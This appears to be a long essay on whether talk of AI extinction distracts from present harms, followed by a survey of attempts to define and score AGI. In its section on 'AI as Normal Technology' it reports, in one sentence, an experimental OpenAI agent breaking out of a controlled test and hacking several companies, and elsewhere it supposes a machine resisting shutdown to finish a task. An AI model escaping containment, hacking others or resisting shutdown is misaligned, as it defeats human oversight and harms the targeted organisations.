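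## Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms

In September 2026, Jensen Huang called fears of extinction a "distraction", repeating a charge that critics of the AI industry had made popular three years earlier. The best-known case for it is Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, by Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. The magazine printed the article in February 2024 as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction".

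Hanna and Bender list harms from AI systems already on sale, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. They say corporate labs publish papers that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and they want lawmakers to rely on research into existing harms instead.

Language models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so Hanna and Bender's claim in the article that such models cannot reason has aged badly, as has their comparison of the models to Magic 8 Balls, the fortune-telling toys. Their argument about present harms doesn't depend on that claim, because a biased program does the same damage whether or not it can reason.

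### The argument and its three versions

In its strongest form, the distraction argument goes like this:

1. The public, lawmakers and research funders can deal with only so many AI problems at once.
2. AI systems are already harming people, in ways that researchers have documented.
3. Extinction by AI is speculative.
4. Talk of extinction takes up attention that would otherwise go to the harms people already suffer.
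5. So the talk does damage, even if everyone who engages in it is sincere.

Many critics add that the talk benefits AI companies. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, cite a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which said that visions of an all-powerful machine encourage investment and let a few executives dominate the debate about rules. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper is not a neutral one.)

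The fourth step is the hardest to establish. It could mean that extinction talk lowers public concern about present harms, takes up lawmakers' time, or takes research money, and each of these could be true without the others.

### Public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, used three online experiments to test whether talk of extinction draws public concern away from AI's present harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024 (Study 1), 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May (Study 2), and 4,800 Americans in June (Study 3).

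Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep their tone consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much impact it would have.

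The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating. A dash means Hoes and Gilardi report no such result for that study.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
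| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Most of the ratings in the last three rows rose slightly, when they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 percent threshold, three or four of 69 tests would appear to show an effect on average even if none existed. After they corrected for this, only the two results in the top row and the 0.18 in Study 1 were clearly more than chance.

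The drop of 0.42 points in Study 2 is the best evidence for distraction in the experiments, though it narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. Study 3 had more participants and found a rise of 0.11 on the same question. Its reported figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so a true drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale would be surprising. Any effect on public concern is probably small and could be in either direction.

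The article's title is therefore slightly too strong. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

Participants in Study 3 rated immediate harms as much more likely than existential ones, but gave both about the same score for impact. Since extinction would be worse than any amount of biased hiring, they probably didn't use the impact scale literally.

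A survey experiment of this kind can't show much about politics. A participant can give every danger a ten, but a newspaper has only one front page and a parliament has a limited number of sitting days. The participants also read five headlines in one session, after a year in which warnings of extinction had been in the news. Even the control group had probably seen some of those warnings, so the experiments measure the effect of a few more headlines, not of the whole debate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

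Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want stronger rules on AI, make nearly the opposite complaint in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, arguing that extinction talk has failed to mobilise the public at all. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the message is about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. If they are right, extinction talk is a poor way to win public support, but also unlikely to distract people from other worries.

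### The summit at Bletchley Park

The claim about lawmakers' time can be examined through the AI Safety Summit that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In its introduction to the event, the UK government limited the summit mostly to frontier AI and to two kinds of risk: misuse, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems.

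Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union federations from Britain, Europe and the United States, protested in an open letter. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the letter at length. The signatories called the summit a closed event, "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems. They wrote that many people already faced harms such as "being fired from your job by algorithm, or unfairly profiled for a loan".

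The letter criticized both the summit's subject and its guest list. These were separate complaints, since a meeting about extinction could have included trade unions. The complaint about guests was stronger, because people who had lost jobs or been refused loans because of an algorithm knew things that ministers and executives did not. The complaint about the subject treated the whole agenda as remote, although criminal use of chatbots was already a realistic prospect in 2023.

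Critics also disliked the word "frontier". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes an industry group's definition of frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this definition excludes every existing model. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, had called the word a "moving-target term that excludes the existing models from governance". The usual definition covers existing models but still leaves out the narrow programs that decide on loans and benefits.

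In defence of the agenda, CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* notes that British officials wanted a specific conversation because bodies such as the G7 and the OECD already dealt with other aspects of AI. Swoboda and colleagues compare the summit to a climate summit, which people don't expect to cover air pollution. Present harms also received some attention. The UK government's discussion paper for the summit listed social harms alongside misuse and loss of control. According to the government's record of the summit, participants had a "substantive discussion" of wider effects on society, though the harms they recognised as "particularly pressing" were misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability.

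### Harris and the word "existential"

Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, gave a speech at the American embassy in London on the day the summit opened (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity, and demanded global action. She then described a pensioner who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked similar questions about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and about a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition.

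Harris used "existential" differently from philosophers, since the pensioner's loss threatens only his own life or livelihood. Her examples show that a harm can be total for the person who suffers it, but they leave open how a government should compare that harm with a smaller chance of a much larger disaster. Using the same word for both doesn't help with that comparison.

She proposed that "AI safety" cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. She announced a US AI Safety Institute to test models, and said that ten philanthropies had committed an initial $200 million to causes such as protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination. The vice president thus used the occasion of a summit about extreme risks to talk about health insurance and announce money for present harms. This is some evidence that talk of extinction does not draw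 attention away from present harms, although she spoke at the embassy and not as part of the summit's own agenda.

### What laws and budgets did next

Extinction talk does not seem to have taken over lawmaking. If it had, the years after the summit should have brought many laws about extreme risks and few about present harms.

| Where | Extreme risks | Present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Safety-test reports from developers of the largest models | Bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses |
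| California, 2024 | Governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | Governor signed bills on deepfakes |
| European Union, 2024 | Duties for makers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Bans on some uses, and rules for hiring and credit software |
| US Congress, 2025 | No comparable law | A crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent |
| UK Parliament, 2025 | No law on frontier models | A crime to make such deepfakes, but looser rules on automated decisions |

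Swoboda and colleagues use the California case against the distraction argument. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that it overlooked the risks from smaller, specialised models, a concern close to the critics' own. He also worried that it would burden the state's AI companies. California did pass a law on frontier models a year later.

We can't know what these lawmakers would have done if they had never heard of extinction by AI. Deepfakes are also easy to legislate against because hardly anyone defends them. The table would show less action on present harms if it covered only the complaints in the 2023 letter. For example, the letter's signatories worried about algorithms that fire people, but two years later Britain loosened its rules on automated decisions.

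But British ministers said that change was meant to help the economy grow, not to free up time for work on extinction risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying its rules on hiring and credit software to reduce burdens on business. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, including both the safety tests and the parts on bias. Since 2023, the wish for growth has probably held back rules on present harms more than fear of extinction has.

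Public budgets provide better evidence for the critics. Britain gave its Frontier AI Taskforce an initial £100 million in 2023 and then turned it into the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute therefore set aside bias, a present harm, in favour of larger dangers. However, the same announcement gave it a new team to work on crimes that are already happening, including fraud and images of child abuse.

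*The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) describes a subtler effect that counting laws would also miss. Salvaggio thinks that people who fear AGI have shaped the vocabulary of policy meetings, so that participants discuss laws to stop AGI from controlling society while "neatly avoiding discussions of how AI companies might" do so. Such talk can do damage even if it takes no time away from other topics, because it can change which remedies people think of. This fits Entman's account of framing, but Salvaggio's evidence is his own experience of such meetings, and other participants may remember them differently.

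### Research money

AI safety researchers mostly study how to keep very capable systems under control, while AI ethics researchers mostly study fairness, accountability and the effects of systems in use. If the two groups compete for the same money, more funding for one may mean less for the other.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how far apart the two fields are. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classed 2,874 of these as pure safety papers, 2,959 as pure ethics papers, and only 609, or 9.5 percent, as mixed, meaning they contained keywords from both fields.

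They also found that about 83 percent of collaborations were between two safety authors or two ethics authors. Only 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected through five or fewer co-authorships, compared with the 21.5 percent expected if the labels had been random.

The gap between safety and ethics research is real, but Roytburg and Miller overstate it when they call it a "schism". Among researchers with at least two papers in the collection, 51 percent were themselves mixed. Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the two fields is fragile, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the fields. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 percent. Most of that fragility therefore comes from the way a few prolific authors connect any research network, and has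 little to do with safety and ethics.

None of this evidence measures funding. Two groups that rarely write papers together may have separate funders, in which case they take little money from each other. The nearly equal numbers of papers don't suggest that safety research has displaced ethics research at these conferences, but they can't show how much ethics research there would have been without the safety research. Roytburg and Miller also point to subjects the groups share under different names. For instance, ethics researchers who want automated decisions to be transparent face much the same problem as safety researchers who try to interpret what happens inside a model.

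Scott Alexander argued in 2021, in Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, that research on long-term risks depended on donors such as Elon Musk and the Long-Term Future Fund, and that critics were wrong about where its money came from. The fund finances work on threats to humanity. If it gave up on AI, he wrote, it would probably spend the money on preventing nuclear war or pandemics rather than on addressing biased algorithms.

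That answer was good in 2021, but it has become weaker since governments began spending public money. The £100 million for the British taskforce could have gone to a regulator that investigates hiring software. Researchers' time is also limited, and a doctoral student who spends four years on one problem can't spend those years on another.

### Acemoglu and Alexander

Alexander's article was the second of two replies to the economist Daron Acemoglu. In the *Washington Post* in 2021, Acemoglu told readers to fear AI for "what it is now", not for what it might become, and ended by advising them to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". According to MIT News, he argued for oversight of AI's effects on jobs, criminal justice and democratic debate.

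In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, Alexander reconstructed the argument roughly as follows:

1. Some people say that AI might be dangerous in the future.
2. AI is dangerous now.
3. So AI will not be dangerous in the future.

Present harms from AI are no evidence against future ones. Alexander compared arguing otherwise to arguing that climate change can't cause famine by 2100 because it is already causing hurricanes. Present harms may even be weak evidence for future ones, if people cause both by deploying systems they don't understand.

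Alexander also questioned Acemoglu's evidence of present harm. Acemoglu stressed lost jobs, but a study he had co-written found only that workplaces adopting AI hired fewer people for other roles. It found no detectable effect on employment or wages across occupations or industries. So in 2021, Acemoglu's main example of a present harm was also partly a forecast.

But Acemoglu may not have meant the third line. Some of Alexander's readers suggested that Acemoglu was talking about priorities, because public interest in AI is limited and people should spend it on the larger danger. The next day, Alexander suggested that two worries can be complements, so that more of one leads to more of the other, or substitutes, so that more of one leaves less for the other. For example, concern about police violence probably increases concern about police who fake evidence. Outside AI, he could think of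 almost no case in which people treat two worries as substitutes, and he said that nobody argues we should ignore nuclear war because smaller wars are going on today.

That goes too far, because people who manage a fixed budget make such comparisons all the time. A health ministry has to choose between preparing for the next pandemic and treating this winter's pneumonia. Alexander himself remembered an article arguing that money for curing disabilities should go to supporting disabled people instead. The distraction argument is therefore strongest when a single body, such as a research council or a parliamentary committee, has to choose, and much weaker as a complaint about what private donors or worried citizens do.

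Acemoglu now sides with neither camp. He told Fortune (2026) that you would need "your head in the sand" to think of today's AI as a stochastic parrot, but he also rejected the belief that everything will work out fine.

### How scarce is attention?

Richards and colleagues give the critics' best answer to Alexander in a 2023 essay. They point out that governments pass only a certain number of laws each year, and that people take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a whole society can focus on one subject. They compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which could happen but which governments spend little on preventing because they have more pressing problems. Calling extinction by AI a global priority, they conclude, "necessarily implies" taking resources from present concerns.

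Talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms if the total attention paid to AI is fixed, but that total can grow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a committee used to hold two hearings a year on AI, both about present harms. After a wave of warnings it holds twelve, eight on extinction and four on present harms. The share about present harms has fallen from all of the hearings to a third, but their number has doubled. A critic could correctly cite the drop in share, and a defender could correctly cite the rise in number. Neither figure shows what the committee gave up to make room for the ten extra hearings, and that work may have had nothing to do with AI.

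Richards and colleagues give a better example, in which preventing extinction and reducing present harms call for different rules. A government that fears a rogue AI may restrict the publication of models, because nobody can recall a model once it is published. The same restriction could make it harder for outsiders to examine models for bias and could help large companies keep out rivals. More hearings would not remove this conflict. Swoboda and colleagues reject most of the distraction argument but concede that such trade-offs exist.

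The philosopher Huw Price (2024) objects to the asteroid style of reasoning in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a limit at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which he puts at about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

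By that standard, anyone who dismisses extinction by AI needs to be extremely sure, and few critics have tried to show that they are. But Price's principle covers only when to take a danger seriously, not how much to spend on it. Richards and colleagues could accept the principle, since they support some research on extinction and object only to making it a global priority.

### Jensen Huang's version

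In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned the United Nations about AI's risks to humanity. Ruberry reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang called such fears "not grounded on science" on the podcast *The Ezra Klein Show*. Huang added that if labs insist they can't control their products, "we have to shut the labs down". He told CBS News that predictions of humanity's destruction within a few years were irresponsible (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, 2026). He put the chance that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero and opposed new laws on AI.

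Huang's remark about shutting the labs resembles the choice that Lazar, Howard and Narayanan gave the signatories of the extinction statement in 2023. The remark is a fair challenge to a company that says its own product might kill everyone, and it implies that the fear would deserve drastic action if it were justified. His estimate of zero is harder to defend. If someone gives an event zero probability, no evidence can change their mind, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. He probably meant that the chance is too small to matter, which is a reasonable view about the next four years but is little guide to the decades after them.

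Hanna and Bender wanted regulators to stop thinking about extinction and deal with surveillance, discrimination and wage theft. In 2023 many of the critics also suspected AI companies of using talk of extinction to avoid rules on the products they were selling. Huang, too, wants people to stop talking about extinction, but he does not want new rules. A lawmaker who agreed with him would leave alone the facial recognition and hiring software that Hanna and Bender would want regulated.

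## The attempt to define artificial general intelligence

People who call extinction by AI a distraction often mean that it depends on a machine nobody has built. To tell whether anyone has built it, we need a definition of AGI and a test for it. The term is older than any such test, and Mark Gubrud used it in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). AGI has since become the goal of several companies, a condition in a contract worth billions of dollars and, from October 2025, something measured with a score out of 100.

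### Ten abilities with equal weight

The score comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. Thirty-three people wrote it, including Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and Eric Schmidt, who have all warned about advanced AI, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models. They define AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

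To turn this definition into a test, Hendrycks and his co-writers borrowed the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed it over a century by giving many people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well or badly. Each group suggests an underlying ability. The AGI test adapts ten abilities from the theory and gives each one ten points, so a model that scores all 100 counts as AGI.

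| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
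| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | Name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
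| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues split each ability's ten points among narrower skills. In reasoning, for example, GPT-5 lost two of the four points for induction and the single point for adaptation, the ability to infer an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". The researchers specify tasks rather than a fixed list of questions, so a company can't get full marks by training a model on the answers. But people have to grade the models by hand, and two graders may disagree.

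Both models scored zero for storing new memories. A language model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, so it doesn't learn from a correction as a new employee would. Developers compensate by having the model reread or search long records of earlier work. Hendrycks and his colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" because they make a model look more general than it is. They expect the workarounds to fail on jobs that need weeks of accumulated experience.

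### One model, several verdicts

GPT-5's score of 57 percent depends on weighting all ten abilities equally. A publisher choosing a model for desk work might instead give knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning 20 percent each, and divide the remaining 20 percent equally among the other six abilities. GPT-5 scored 90, 100, 100 and 70 percent on the first four, which would contribute 72 points. It averaged 35 percent on the other six, which would add 7, for a total of 79 percent.

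A hospital that wants an assistant able to learn its routines might instead give the three memory abilities 20 percent each and divide the remaining 40 percent among the other seven. Memory would then contribute 16 points (0.2 × (40 + 0 + 40)) and the other seven, on which GPT-5 averaged 70 percent, would contribute 28, giving the model a score of 44. The pass mark of 75 in the table below is invented.

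| Scoring rule | GPT-5's result | With a pass mark of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 57 | Fails |
| Extra weight on desk work | 79 | Passes |
| Extra weight on memory | 44 | Fails |
| At least half marks in every ability | 5 abilities out of 10 | Fails, whatever its total |

The definition requires 100 percent, which means full marks in every area, so no choice of weights would make GPT-5 count as AGI. The weights affect only how close it seems, but anyone who reads its 57 percent as "more than halfway there" has accepted them. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weightings could be reasonable and that the total could mislead. They give the example of a model that scores 90 percent overall but zero for storing memories, which would be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

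Their critics want a formula that penalises weak spots. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a model with no lasting memory still earns nine points for scoring 90 percent on speed. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses averages that lower the result for such gaps. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0 to 30 percent, the ordinary average would rise from 57 to 60, but the geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54.

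Strict formulas also require arbitrary choices. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces GPT-5's zero score with a tiny positive number and reports a mean of 16 percent. A number 100 times larger, though still tiny, would have given about 25 percent. Fourati prefers a measure that averages over many rules, from lenient to harsh, and gives GPT-5 a score of 24 percent.

The choice of weights matters less for people. Someone who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on the others, so most sensible weightings would rank people in much the same order. Almost no healthy adult gets perfect marks in mathematics but cannot remember the previous day. The score of a machine with uneven abilities depends much more on the weights, and psychologists did not design the theory for machines.

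*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI definitions, identifies one safeguard in the list of ten abilities. Psychologists fixed the list in advance, so nobody can drop the hard parts after seeing what a model is good at. But the definition does not specify whether performing when prompted is enough, and it leaves out autonomy. A model could therefore score 100 and do nothing until a user asked, which would make it very different from the machine with an open-ended goal that Musk described to Pinker in 2018.

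### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) grades AI systems by how well they perform and by whether they are narrow or general. An "emerging" system is as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" system matches the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel classify AlphaGo, which plays only Go, as a narrow virtuoso and chatbots such as Google's Bard as emerging AGI.

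According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the ladder treats generality as all or nothing. They propose five grades of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. These grades would help describe a model that does most office work well but can't follow a film, since calling it either narrow or general would be misleading.

A 2025 update using the levels rated current AI as emerging and not yet competent, according to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*. In February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a specialist in language argued in *Nature* that, "by reasonable standards", generally intelligent machines already existed (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Models of roughly the same generation were therefore judged to be 57 percent of the way to AGI, at its lowest level, or already there.

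Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied to the *Nature* article that success on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, does not entail general intelligence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traced the article's argument to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a thing does, not what it is made of. Philosophers have debated functionalism for decades, but a government worried about danger mostly doesn't need to settle the question, because a program that breaks into a bank does the same damage whether or not it understands what a bank is.

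In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed rating a system with a profile of its abilities instead of a single grade. They would test it on ten faculties with unpublished questions and compare it with a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school and did the same tasks under the same conditions. A system in the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. Unlike the Hendrycks list, theirs includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), and leaves speed to be measured separately. The profiles in the paper are hypothetical because good tests of several faculties, including learning, do not exist yet.

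The two groups also disagree about tools. Burnell and his co-writers would test the whole system, including any built-in search engine or calculator, because that is what people will use. They admit that this is like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues think relying on search hides a weak memory. Whether tools are allowed can matter more than any weighting. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, point out that language models are mediocre chess players at best, but one allowed to download a chess program is superhuman.

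### AGI in a contract

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by its economic effects, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A great deal of money came to depend on the idea because Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, held commercial rights to its technology that would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause's wording over seven years.

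- **2019.** OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as preferred partner.
- **2023.** A private agreement, which the news site The Information later described, counted AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.
- **October 2025.** OpenAI would declare AGI, and an independent panel of experts would verify the declaration.
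- **April 2026.** Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total.

The 2026 payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to OpenAI (2026), whose announcement does not mention AGI. Willison took this to mean that the clause no longer applied. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* interprets the phrase the same way and puts the revenue share at 20 percent.

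Under the older terms, OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to deny it, so they needed a test that neither could manipulate. Profit is easy to measure but a poor sign of intelligence. Hendrycks et al. note that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. A panel of experts would have faced the same question of what AGI means, with a large sum of money depending on the answer. The two companies eventually agreed to use calendar dates instead.

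### The case against the concept

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks that no definition will rescue the term. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, he calls AGI an illusion that distorts policy on digital technology and distracts from it. He finds three mistakes in the idea:

1. People imagine intelligence as one general power that a machine could have without limit.
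2. They credit machines with goals of their own and a wish to survive.
3. They assume that a machine that could out-think everyone would also have unlimited physical power.

He concludes that governments should stop preparing for AGI and make rules for particular uses of AI.

Mueller is most convincing about physical power, since AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, as Richards and colleagues argued in 2023. But a machine could do enormous harm with much less than unlimited power, for instance by hacking or persuading people to act for it. His point about goals has the same problem as Pinker's in 2018, since a machine could resist being switched off just because it had a task to finish. Rules about particular uses are hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because its maker doesn't know in advance what customers will do with it.

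In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace today's debates about artificial general intelligence to the science fiction of the 1990s, above all to Vernor Vinge's "Singularity", the moment when machines would rapidly surpass human intelligence. They call it a scandal that this dream still shapes debate. But an idea's origin does not show whether it is true. H. G. Wells, for example, described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, which Leo Szilard read the year before he thought of the chain reaction.

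Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a company may one day build something that meets a reasonable definition of AGI, but they deny that this would be a milestone. They call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy". An explosion proved that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the consequences for the war and world politics followed quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to arrive without such proof or such rapid consequences.

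Their reasoning draws on *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay they published in 2025, and goes roughly like this:

1. A test measures a system's capability, meaning which tasks it can do correctly.
2. Capability changes the economy only once people adopt it, and they have to develop products, train staff, reorganise their work and change laws first. With electricity and computers this took decades.
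3. Danger depends on power, meaning what a system is in a position to do to the world, and people decide how much power to give it.
4. So an announcement that somebody has built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

Attempts to define artificial general intelligence keep failing. A definition based on impact, like OpenAI's, describes the state of the world rather than the system. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it run experiments on patients, so no laboratory test can settle the question. A definition based on how the system works internally is hard to check. One based on test results encourages companies to build systems that pass the test but aren't very useful.

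The claim about adoption is well supported for useful work, but misuse can spread faster, because a fraudster can start using AI in an afternoon while a hospital needs years to rebuild its routines around it. The claim about power understates the risk, because a capable enough system can sometimes take power that nobody gave it. The experimental OpenAI agent did this in 2026 when it broke out of a controlled test and hacked several companies. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that this was a failure of security, which people can improve. That is a good answer as long as security improves as fast as the agents do.

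Hendrycks and colleagues agree with critics of their definition that dangerous AI could arrive before AGI. They list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can engineer a pandemic, AI that can attack power grids, and AI that can do all the research needed to improve AI. Bengio, who co-wrote the definition, said in February 2026 that the world might already have AI with dangerous capabilities, according to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026). Because AI's abilities are so uneven, he doubted that AGI would be the next big breakthrough. A government that waits for someone to declare AGI before preparing for such dangers may therefore act too late.

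### Is it still a mistake to mix up machine learning and general AI?

In 2018 people could treat machine learning and general AI as opposites, because machine learning had produced only narrow systems. By 2026 it had produced both the most plausible candidates for AGI and most spam filters, so knowing that a system uses machine learning no longer helps much in judging how general it is. People who complain about "conflation" may mean any of three things, only one of which is always an error.

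That one is using a single word in two senses within an argument. "AGI" itself now makes this easy:

1. Companies have already built AGI.
2. AGI could escape human control and wipe us out.
3. So companies have already built something that could wipe us out.

The first premise may be true if AGI means DeepMind's "emerging" level, while the second is about something closer to superintelligence. The conclusion might still be true, but this argument doesn't support it because AGI changes meaning between the premises. The sceptic's argument that chatbots are AI and chatbots are harmless, so AI is harmless, fails in the same way.

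### From today's systems to later ones

Extrapolating from existing systems to future ones is legitimate in principle, although it also gets called conflation. It needs a reason to believe that the trend will continue. For example, the total in the Hendrycks table rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that rate it would reach 100 early in 2029. But 23 of the 43 points GPT-5 lacked were for storing memories, retrieving them and speed, where the score had not changed. Reaching 100 would require a way to improve those, and the overall trend does not show that anyone will find one.

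In a survey published in March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 475 researchers whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, and 76 percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Tech Policy Press' *Most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent* used the figure to argue that policymakers were acting on hype. The headline claimed more than the survey question could support, because a researcher could doubt that scaling would be enough and still expect someone to find the missing method soon.

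Since then AI has improved faster than many people expected.

| Measure | Earlier | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, puzzles whose rules the player has to discover | Under 1 percent for frontier models (March 2026) | 70.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, or 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions from many disciplines | 8 percent for the best model (early 2025) | 74.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with tools |
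| The 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics | At most four resolved in any year | 32 resolved in about six months |

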